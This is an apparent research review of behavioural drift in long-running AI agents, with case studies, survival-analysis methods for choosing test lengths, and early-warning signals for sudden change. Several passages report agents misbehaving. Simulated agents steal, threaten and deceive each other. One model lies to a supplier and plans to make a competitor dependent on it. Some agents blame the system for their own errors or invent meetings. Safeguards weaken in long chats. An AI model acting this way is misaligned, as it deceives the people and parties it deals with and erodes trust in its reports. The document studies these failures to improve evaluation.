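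The most detailed individual case is Kade, an agent that ran on Claude and committed no violations in the all-Claude world. In the Mixed world, Flora burned down Kade's home and the library, twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The paper treats this as "normative drift", meaning that Kade adopted the norms of the agents around it. But all three acts targeted Flora, which had obviously provoked Kade, and they were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. This looks more like a single retaliation than a lasting change. The Grok agents are better evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of their actions among themselves and 0.4 per cent in the Mixed world.

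Each of these timelines comes from the one "representative" run that Emergence AI published for that world. The company says it ran each configuration several times with similar overall results, but it makes no statistical claims about the models. Its counts also differ between accounts, with 352 crimes in the Mixed world on the website and 237 in the paper. It has an interest in the conclusions too, since it built the platform and argues on the same web page that long-running agents need formally verified safety systems. The released logs partly make up for this, because others can use them to check when each change began.

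### Figures that come from a model of drift

*Agent Drift* projects a 42 per cent fall in task success, but all 847 of its workflows are simulated. The result is easy to mistake for a field measurement because the paper's table gives success rates of 87.3 and 50.6 per cent, with p-values below 0.001, and the text mentions observation windows of up to 18 months. The small p-values show only that the difference is too large to be explained by random variation within the simulation. They do not establish whether real agents behave the same way.

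The comparison would be hard to interpret even with real data. It compares workflows that score below 0.70 on the paper's stability index with workflows that score above 0.85, rather than following the same agents from early to late in a run. The index includes the rate of human intervention and the pattern of errors, so low-scoring workflows would probably do worse on any measure of success.

Some of the simulated curves have the shape of a metastable state. For example, coordination between agents stays fairly steady for 200 interactions and then falls sharply. That shape follows from the simulation's assumptions. Both this pattern and the paper's estimate that tests of under 50 turns catch only a quarter of eventual drift are reasonable hypotheses to test on real agents.

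### Shops and other businesses

Anthropic's Project Vend shows how many things can change during a real deployment. In spring 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. IntuitionLabs attributes the shop's early losses to an unwise discount scheme and other errors. These problems were present from the start, so they provide little evidence about drift.

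A different kind of episode began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning it was telling customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. When staff objected, it wrote to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where the team told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to running the shop. Anthropic said it didn't know why the episode began or how the agent recovered.

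The agent had worked for more than two weeks without behaving this way, and then it changed quickly. But staff were talking to it throughout, and their objections may have prolonged the episode. The date may have mattered too, since it gave the agent a ready-made explanation. The behaviour also lasted only about a day, so it interrupted the steady phase rather than ending it.

Later in 2025 the shop did much better and mostly made a profit. By then Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools and added a second agent as its manager. These changes overlapped, so the sales record can't show how much each contributed, and none of the improvement counts as drift.

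Sometimes customers cause the change. A related agent ran a kiosk in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, starting with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters had systematically manipulated it into giving its stock away. The same agent might have traded sensibly for months if its customers had only wanted to buy snacks.

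News reports of this kind also describe each business at only one moment. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes an AI-run café in Stockholm two weeks after it opened. The store in San Francisco was losing money in September 2026. These are different businesses in different cities, and journalists tend to visit when there is something striking to report, so the two cases are not evidence of early success followed by decline.

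### Model updates and operators

A model update can change how an agent treats its suppliers and rivals even when its instructions stay the same. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price-fixing less than earlier models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned less. Claude Fable 5 then returned to the old tactics, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. For instance, it lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it.

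Operators can also end a phase that might have continued. The AI Village, a public project by AI Digest, has run several agents together since April 2025. Each has its own computer, and they share a group chat for a few hours on weekdays. The organisers set new goals every few weeks and replace older models with newer ones, and for a time visitors could talk to the agents. During 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro began attributing its problems to a faulty computer and published a plea for help, though many of them came from its own misplaced clicks. The vending machine agents had similarly blamed the system for their own mistakes. The organisers stepped in to encourage Gemini, so nobody knows how long the phase would have lasted.

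### Long conversations with the public

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. This is stronger evidence than most reports of drift because OpenAI has the data and the admission goes against its interest.

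It is unclear from the statement whether the safeguards weaken gradually, fail suddenly after a steady phase, or simply have more chances to fail. Usage data alone would not settle the question, because people who talk to a chatbot for hours may differ from people who ask one question. Someone in a crisis may return to the same subject dozens of times and phrase it differently each time, so that the model receives harder messages as well as a longer history.

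In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations. The autumn 2026 trials of sycophancy and companion chatbots still found more failures as conversations grew longer. Both results can be true, because a model can improve overall and still do worse in its fiftieth turn than in its fifth.

### What one long run can establish

A single uncontrolled run can disprove a general claim. The FBI report shows that a model capable of running the business well can also abandon it over a late delivery. Gemini 2.0 Flash's recovery shows that such a breakdown can be temporary. The Claude world shows that ten agents can go nine days without a flagged deception and then start deceiving one another, so a one-week trial doesn't prove that agents will stay honest for two weeks.

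Such a run can't show how often the same thing would happen, or why it happened. A run without problems also can't show that an agent will be safe for the same length of time in future, since another copy might have failed on the second day. An investigator can look for the cause by replaying the run, but only if somebody kept a copy of the agent's state from before the change and a dated list of everything people altered. If Anthropic had such a copy of its shopkeeper from 30 March, it could restart the agent several times with the same messages but a different calendar date, to test whether April Fool's Day was the reason it claimed to own a blazer.

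## How long a test must run

Evaluators usually have to judge a long deployment from much shorter test runs. They can use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, to work out what such runs can establish. Here, "failure" means any event the evaluator chooses in advance, such as an agent's first false statement to a customer or the end of a steady phase.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

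The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. The survival curve gives the share of runs that have not failed after n steps. If the hazard at step 1 is h₁, at step 2 h₂ and so on, that share is

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

A survival curve never rises, and it can fall even if the agent is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. The hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given step after surviving all the earlier ones, shows whether the agent is getting worse.

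Many runs end before they fail, because the task is finished or the budget runs out. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that its lifetime is longer than the record by an unknown amount. The usual way to include censored runs is the Kaplan–Meier method. For each step, it calculates the share of runs still under observation that did not fail, then multiplies these shares together.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail at step 50, another 40 run out of budget at step 60, and 5 of the remaining 50 fail at step 80. Dividing all 15 failures by 100 runs suggests that 85 per cent survive. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, because only 50 runs were still going when the last five failed.

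The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to failure. If an agent uses up its budget because it keeps repeating the same steps, the runs that drop out are those most likely to fail next, and the estimate will be too favourable.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an evaluator completes 100 runs of 1,000 steps without a failure. If the hazard h, the chance of failure at each step, is constant, its 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 3 in 100,000. At that value, the chance of no failures in 100,000 steps, (1 − h)^100,000, is 5 per cent. Completing 1,000 runs of 100 steps without a failure would give the same limit, because the total number of steps is the same.

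With a hazard of 3 in 100,000 per step, however, a single run of 100,000 steps has a 95 per cent chance of failing. The 100 short runs contain as many steps as the one long run, so under a constant hazard both are equally likely to finish without a failure. The test hasn't ruled out a hazard this high, though the true one may be far smaller.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a deployment of N steps has at most a chance q of failing, the evaluator needs

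N × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

clean steps. That is about 28 times the length of the deployment for a risk of 10 per cent, and about 300 times for 1 per cent. For a deployment of 100,000 steps and a risk of 10 per cent, it means about 2,800 clean runs of 1,000 steps.

Suppose instead that every run spends its first 5,000 steps in a bottleneck, where the system moves slowly past a vanished equilibrium. The same 100 runs of 1,000 steps would again show no failures, as would another 2,700 runs of that length, but every run longer than 5,000 steps would fail. The evaluator could have used the original 100,000 steps for 16 runs of 6,000 steps, and all 16 would have failed.

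Many short runs can therefore replace a long one only if the hazard stays constant over time. A test with no failures can't check this assumption, because it provides no failure times to compare.

A test with only a few long runs can also miss failures that affect a small share of runs. If 5 per cent of runs are bound to fail from the start, perhaps because the agent misreads its first email, 100 runs have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but 16 runs have only a 56 per cent chance.

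### The hazard under each explanation

Independent errors produce a constant hazard, and so do noise-driven escapes from a metastable state once the system has settled into it. An evaluator therefore can't tell the two apart from a survival curve alone. Letting runs continue after the first failure helps, if the task allows it, because the agent should behave as it did before after an independent error but stay in a new regime after an escape.

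Even a system without noise can produce a constant hazard. The time a run takes to leave a saddle depends on the logarithm of its starting distance from the saddle. If the starting distances are spread evenly between zero and the distance that counts as leaving, the share of runs still nearby after t steps is e^(−λt), where λ is the saddle's repulsion rate. Random failures at a constant rate produce the same curve.

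Runs that enter a bottleneck from similar starts stay safe for a long time and then fail close together. An evaluator needs only a few runs to recognise this pattern, provided they are long enough to fail. Suppose three runs all fail between steps 4,000 and 6,000. Under a constant hazard with an average lifetime of 5,000 steps, each run would have a 15 per cent chance of failing in that window, so all three would do so in about one of every 300 such tests.

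The hazard can also appear to fall because the runs differ, even if no agent becomes more reliable. If half of the runs have a constant hazard of 1 per cent per step and half have 10 per cent, the average starts at 5.5 per cent. After 30 steps most of the higher-hazard runs have gone, and the average hazard among the survivors is 1.5 per cent.

| Explanation | Hazard as the run continues | What a clean short test implies about longer runs |
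|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | constant | an upper limit on their risk |
| Chance escape | constant, once the system has settled | an upper limit on their risk |
| Saddle, with evenly spread starts | constant | an upper limit on their risk |
| Bottleneck or slow variable, with similar starts | near zero, then a steep rise | nothing beyond the length of the test |
| Mixture of reliable and unreliable runs | falls | an upper limit that is probably too high |

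### Compounding error

The simplest rival to metastability is that small errors add up. If an agent makes an error with probability p at each step, independently of what came before, and any error ruins the run, the share of runs that succeed after n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a constant probability p = 0.001 of failing at each step, about 90 per cent of runs last at least 100 steps, 37 per cent last 1,000 and one in 22,000 lasts 10,000. The agent doesn't change during a run, but a typical run goes hundreds of steps without failing and then fails, which looks like the end of a steady phase.

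Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how much small gains in accuracy matter. Half the runs are still free of errors after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps when p is 1 per cent and 693 when it is 0.1 per cent. They state that the formula assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and an agent that never corrects itself. Their experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant.

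In these experiments, a model gets a list of common words, each with a number attached. At every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error by turn 15 in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

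To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a controlled mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more errors when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, so length alone did little harm, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

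Self-conditioning can't hasten the first error, because until then there are no errors to copy, but it makes later errors more frequent. Suppose an agent errs at 0.1 per cent of steps while its history is clean and at 5 per cent once the history contains an error. On average it works cleanly for about 1,000 steps, then makes an error about every 20. The agent therefore has two wells. It tends to stay in the good one until a chance first error moves it to the bad one, where its history tends to get worse. Compounding error of this kind is a simple mechanism for metastability rather than a competing explanation.

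How long the agent stays in the bad state depends on how long old errors keep influencing its output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested this in long answers by altering the text a model had already produced. The share of errors in all the earlier text had roughly twice the effect of the share in the last ten items, so old errors didn't lose their influence quickly. Greater length also lowered accuracy when the share of errors was held fixed.

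Models seem to differ in how much high baseline accuracy protects them from the effects of wrong earlier turns. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the correlation between GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same spatial puzzles with and without wrong earlier turns was only 0.13. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73.

### Half-lives on METR's tasks

The best-known attempt to estimate a hazard for AI agents uses data from METR, a research organisation. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR gave 170 tasks to skilled people and to AI agents, then estimated each agent's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length, in human working time, of tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

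Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard of failure per minute of human working time fits these results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Under this model, the 50 per cent horizon is a half-life. An agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks should succeed at 64 per cent of two-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and the difference from 0.32 is within the margin of error.

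People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine results from people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that lets the hazard change, the Weibull curve

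S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls with time if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who wrote in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

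The difference is largest when an agent must be highly reliable. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours has a 99 per cent horizon of nearly nine minutes if the hazard is constant, but only about 31 seconds if k is 0.6. There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right at such high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR (2026) warns that its own curve has too few parameters to fit the two ends separately, so an agent that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon.

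A more basic problem is that the points on each of these curves come from different tasks, so the curves may not show how the hazard changes within a run. Pooling tasks that have different constant hazards produces a hazard that appears to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ enough in difficulty, constant, falling and rising hazards can all produce a Weibull curve with k below 1, so such a curve doesn't establish that the hazard falls within a run. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53.

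Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during the task. If each task has its own constant hazard, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. The share of one-hour tasks on which both attempts succeed should therefore equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single attempt succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the single-attempt success rate falls to that share at a task length of less than two hours.

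Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older release, attempts made at different times suggested a rising hazard for five leading models. In the newer release, they suggested a rising hazard for three out of five. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, leaving out those with estimated times, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

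Even the positive results could instead arise because tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths. METR's data can't yet show whether an agent that has worked well for an hour is more or less likely to fail in the next one.

### Hazards measured step by step

Researchers can measure the hazard directly by recording the step at which each run fails. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, with its extended reasoning switched off. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. Serval used 20 runs and tracked each kind of error separately.

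In the first 200 steps, 7 of the 20 runs made an error in flagging codes, a hazard of 0.0019 per step. At that rate, about 4 of the other 13 would have failed in the next 200 steps, but the hazard rose to 0.011 and 12 failed. An evaluator who stopped at step 200 would therefore have badly underestimated the risk of flagging errors. The record numbers were right at all 8,000 steps, so an evaluator who checked only those would have seen no risk.

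Part of the rise came from the design, since a code can't reappear after 300 steps until at least 300 steps have passed. When codes reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model didn't miss them more often late in the run. But it did begin to flag new codes as old ones. This happened once among 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times among 3,740 afterwards, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse them with. The rules never changed, so the growing list of codes may have acted as a slow hidden variable.

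Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured hazards on a much larger scale, with 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each step, the agent either keeps waiting or takes the single marshmallow, which ends the run and counts as a failure. Runs with no failure by step 20 are censored.

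The agent failed at the first step in 6.2 per cent of runs and at some point in 17.6 per cent, although the paper's raw counts give a total of 16.6 per cent. Runs that got past the first step therefore had, on average, only about a 0.7 per cent chance of failing at each later step they reached. Anyone who extrapolated from the first step alone would have expected 72 per cent of runs to fail.

Some of this fall comes from combining different kinds of runs. Of the failures the researchers classified, 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o mini. The odds of failing at a given step were also 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult.

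Mixing can't explain a rising hazard, however, and in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked again late in the run. A ten-step test might have missed this second peak, but it is weak evidence of a metastable state. The agent saw the step number every time, so its input was changing, and it knew when the run would end. Agents that gave in early mostly cited temptation, while those that gave in late more often mentioned costs, benefits and fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models are probably reproducing how people talk about waiting, but it is also sensible to mention the remaining time.

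### Meltdowns in longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person under five minutes and the longest over two hours. They report that, across 23,392 runs, reliability fell faster as tasks got longer than would be expected from compounding error. With the standard set-up, the average success rate fell from 76 per cent on short tasks to 52 per cent on very long ones.

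The paper's table doesn't support the comparison. The paper treats long tasks as four times the length of short ones. Its example, Qwen3 30B, had a success rate of 0.758 on short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, on long ones. The model reached only 22 per cent. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, including Mistral Small, which reached 63 per cent against a prediction of about 30. The factor of four is also a guess, and a factor of 5.4 would make the formula fit Qwen3 30B exactly.

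The study's more direct evidence of sudden change is its count of meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Meltdown rates were as high as 19 per cent, with the highest rates among the strongest models. Khanal and colleagues detect a meltdown from the mix of tools in the agent's last five calls. They measure how varied the mix is by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. They record a meltdown when H is above a threshold and has just jumped.

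H is zero when an agent keeps calling the same tool, so a simple loop wouldn't count as a meltdown, but a capable agent that starts using several tools for good reason might count as one. The researchers set the thresholds to match meltdowns that people had identified in a pilot, which helps. However, they attribute the high meltdown rates among strong models to the ambitious strategies these models attempt, and such strategies may also produce varied tool use.

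To control costs, the software stopped any run that repeated the same call three times within six steps or used more than 120,000 input tokens. These limits cut off stuck agents in particular, so the censoring wasn't independent of failure. The runs therefore can't show whether a stuck agent would have recovered, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in Vending-Bench.

### How evaluators choose run lengths now

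Evaluators mostly set the length of a run to measure what an agent can do, not how long it will keep behaving well. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that common limits were too low even to measure capability. With a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, agents solved about 8 per cent of its hacking tasks only after using more than 10 million.

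*More compute, more capability*, a follow-up by AISI in mid-2026, compared budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the strongest models' estimated 80 per cent horizon on these tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

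A run that hits its budget is censored, meaning it stopped before showing what the agent would have done next. The safe way to count it depends on what the test measures. Counting it as a failed attempt can underestimate a dangerous ability, and counting it as a success can overestimate how reliably the agent behaves well.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it wants to find by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. This is a convergence test applied to ability, and ability that has levelled off could start rising again at a budget nobody has tried. The test also doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour has settled, since its ability could level off long before it starts to ignore its instructions.

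Another proposal, from the security company Irregular, is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Beyond that point, extra steps mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error. Those steps are wasted if the test is meant to measure ability, but they show what an agent does after such an error.

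Evaluators also have too few long tasks. In a February 2026 progress report, METR wrote that the tasks behind its original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. It had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, yet its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 still ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. AISI had the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

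### What long runs cost

Long runs cost less than one might expect. AISI's attempts with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Khanal and colleagues limited runs to 70 steps, so their whole study cost an estimated $80 to $120, or about half a cent per run.

A run of 100,000 messages would use about 1.25 billion tokens at the rate of the Vending-Bench agents, which would cost about $1,500 at the top of AISI's price range. Showing that the risk of failure over a deployment of that length is at most 10 per cent would take 28 times as many messages, all without a failure, and cost roughly $43,000. If the test runs are shorter than the deployment, this estimate also assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail at each message.

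The duration of a long test is harder to reduce than its cost, because the steps of a single run must happen in order. At the speed of the Vending-Bench runs, a run of 100,000 messages would take between 10 and 21 days, while an evaluator can do 100 runs of 1,000 messages in parallel in an afternoon.

Evaluators would save that time if they could predict long runs from short ones. AISI lists as an open question whether runs with smaller budgets can predict performance at large budgets. *The Horizon Gap* leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

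## What a monitor should watch and how a test can be designed

Anyone who runs an agent for months would like a warning before its steady behaviour ends. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for similar warnings for about two decades, mostly by checking whether a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances.

### Critical slowing down

Near a saddle-node bifurcation, a system recovers slowly even from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the equation dx/dt = m + x² with m below zero, a small disturbance around the stable equilibrium shrinks at the rate 2√(−m). It halves in about 3.5 time units when m = −0.01 and in about 35 when m = −0.0001.

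An observer can detect slow recovery without disturbing the system, because noise already disturbs it all the time. When recovery is slow, the effects of old disturbances remain when new ones arrive, so the fluctuations get larger and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. As m rises from −0.01 to −0.0001, the variance of x grows tenfold, and its autocorrelation (here, the correlation between values one time unit apart) rises from 0.82 to 0.98. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same two signs for climate systems in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*.

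The warning signs can be reliable under the right conditions. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only when the variance grows faster than linearly, in the way that theory predicts near a bifurcation. In all 100 simulated runs of a two-well system, the method gave a warning before the bifurcation. But it needs a parameter that moves steadily towards the critical value, and it used 100 measurements at each setting of that parameter.

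### Why the warning can fail under constant conditions

In a bottleneck, the equilibrium has already disappeared and m stays the same, so no trend in a parameter leads up to the exit. Disturbances die out more slowly as x approaches zero from below, because they shrink at the rate 2|x|, but this slowing is almost impossible to measure in time. When m = 0.0001, the system takes 157 time units to cross the slow stretch from −0.01 to 0.01, and a disturbance there needs at least 50 units to shrink to about a third of its size. The stretch therefore lasts only about three recovery times, which is far too short for a useful estimate of autocorrelation.

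Escape by chance is even harder to predict, because nothing about the system changes beforehand. If two systems differ only in that one has half the weak noise of the other, its average lifetime can be thousands of times longer, yet both have the same recovery rate. Even a perfect measurement of recovery would therefore not show which system was likely to leave soon. For this reason, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, treat recovery within a state and the risk of leaving it as separate quantities. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) acknowledges that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

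Looking back at failures can make warning signs seem more reliable than they are. A system that leaves a well by chance has just had an unusual series of pushes in one direction, so variance and autocorrelation tend to rise near the end of its record. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) found this pattern in simulated systems whose parameters never changed. An operator who studies only the logs of failed agents will probably find warnings in them. The operator also has to run the same analysis on the logs of agents that didn't fail.

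Correlated noise causes false alarms. Suppose an agent handles each job independently, but hard jobs arrive in batches. Its errors will then come in batches too, and if the batches get longer, the autocorrelation of its error rate will rise although the agent hasn't changed. Chekroun and Lucarini also describe a two-variable system in which disturbances grow before they die out. As one parameter changes, the system's variance rises a thousandfold and its autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, but the system gets no closer to a bifurcation.

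Fast changes in outside conditions are another source of error. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, simulated systems that tip because conditions change too quickly for them to follow. Variance and autocorrelation rose both in the runs that tipped and in those that didn't. Their indicator separated the two groups better, but it uses the changing outside condition as an input, so it offers no obvious help when conditions are constant.

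The exception is a hidden slow variable. If an agent's notes file acts as m and grows towards a critical size, critical slowing down should be visible as the agent takes longer and longer to recover. An investigator could save the file at 20 different sizes, load each version into 100 fresh copies of the agent, and apply Masuda's method with file size as the parameter. This would work only if the file's size determines the behaviour, rather than a particular sentence in it.

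### Tests on beehives and on language-model agents

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten honeybee hives in Italy. Five hives had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. One might have expected the method to work here, because a mite infestation can wear a colony down over months.

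The researchers scored each sign by how often it ranked a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. The plain average temperature did best, at 0.66. But with five hives in each group, chance typically moves such a score by about 0.19, so none of these results is clearly different from 0.5.

Their simulations are more informative about why the signs failed. In a standard model of a colony, a one-year record gave no lasting significant signal at any sampling rate. With a 10,000-day record, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days, too late to help a beekeeper. The real temperatures also had strongly correlated noise.

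Researchers have tested these signs on language-model agents at least twice. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) ran groups of agents, mostly of twelve, that decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. After a calm period, they replaced some agents with others that always chose to dismiss. They recorded an event when at least three quarters of the ordinary agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row.

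Across 84 runs with 18 such events, variance and autocorrelation both scored 0.58 on the same kind of scale. When the researchers limited false alarms to 10 per cent of ordinary windows, the variance alarm came before only one of the 18 events. A random alarm that went off equally often would have come before about two. This is a poor result, but the test conditions were unfavourable to the method. Each window covered only six rounds, and the researchers' fitted model has a single stable state, so the group probably had no bifurcation to approach.

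Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, got a more encouraging result with communities of GPT-4o agents that work, trade and need resources to survive. They gave half the agents in a community instructions to adopt or reject a value such as benevolence, then estimated how far the community's stable size lay above the size at which it would collapse. The smaller this margin, the higher the autocorrelation:

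| Condition | Margin, in residents | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition rejected | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| No instruction | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Power rejected | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Benevolence rejected | 5.4 | 0.993 |

The order is what theory predicts. But the comparison covers different kinds of community and uses only the runs that did not collapse, so it doesn't show that autocorrelation rises in a community that is about to fail. Slow growth from a small starting size may also have raised some of the values.

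Neither test followed a single agent through a long steady phase under constant conditions. The closest evidence on conversations comes from people. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) looked for signs of slowing down in Wikipedia disputes that ended in a personal attack. Its main measure gave a clear signal only in the last five turns before the attack. When the window ended one turn earlier, the signal was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

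### The push test

An investigator can push a system to see how it recovers, instead of waiting for noise to reveal this. Suppose a system in the bottleneck with m = 0.0001 has reached x = 0, the halfway point. By the passage-time formula, it will leave in about 157 time units if nobody disturbs it.

A push to x = 0.1 cuts the remaining time to about 10 units, so the investigator soon sees that the steady phase was temporary.

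A push to x = −0.1 has the opposite effect, sending the system back to an earlier point in the same passage. The system then moves towards zero, covering half the distance in 10 units and 95 per cent of it in 100. It reaches zero after 147 units, keeps going, and leaves 304 units after the push. An investigator who stopped at 100 units would wrongly report that the system had recovered from a large disturbance and must be stable.

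Pushes must therefore go in several directions. They must also vary in size, because a large push can drive a system out of a real well. The table compares the bottleneck with a system at m = −0.0001, which has a stable equilibrium at x = −0.01.

| Push | No equilibrium, starting at 0 | Stable equilibrium, starting at −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | leaves after 157 units | stays |
| up by 0.005 | leaves after 111 units | returns and stays |
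| up to 0.1 | leaves after 10 units | leaves after 10 units |
| down to −0.1 | returns towards 0, leaves after 304 units | returns and stays |

The large upward push produces a result quickly, but the result is the same in both systems. The systems respond differently to the small upward push, though the difference only appears after about 100 time units. If the system is noisy, the investigator would also need many copies of it to see the effect of a small push.

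An agent's state can change in far more than two directions. If it had 100 independent directions and only one led out of the steady phase, a random push would typically put only a tenth of its strength into that direction. It makes more sense to choose pushes that match a suspected cause, and to apply each one and its opposite. For example, an investigator who suspects the notes file could give some copies of the agent a false note that a tool is unreliable, and give others a false note that it always works.

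Untouched copies have to run alongside the pushed ones, because even Kaplanski's undisturbed loops ended in different clusters about a third of the time. Testing five kinds of push in two directions, with 20 copies for each combination and 20 untouched copies, takes 220 runs. If each run continues for 1,000 messages, the test would cost about $3,300 at the rates estimated earlier for long runs.

Some experiments on language models come close to a push test. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk without a set topic. The conversations settled into a narrow range of meanings, even though their vocabulary kept growing. In one condition the researchers injected unrelated text every 30 rounds, and each time the group went back to its old range. However, the injected text did not enter the agents' long-term memory,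 so the experiment did not push this slower part of the state.

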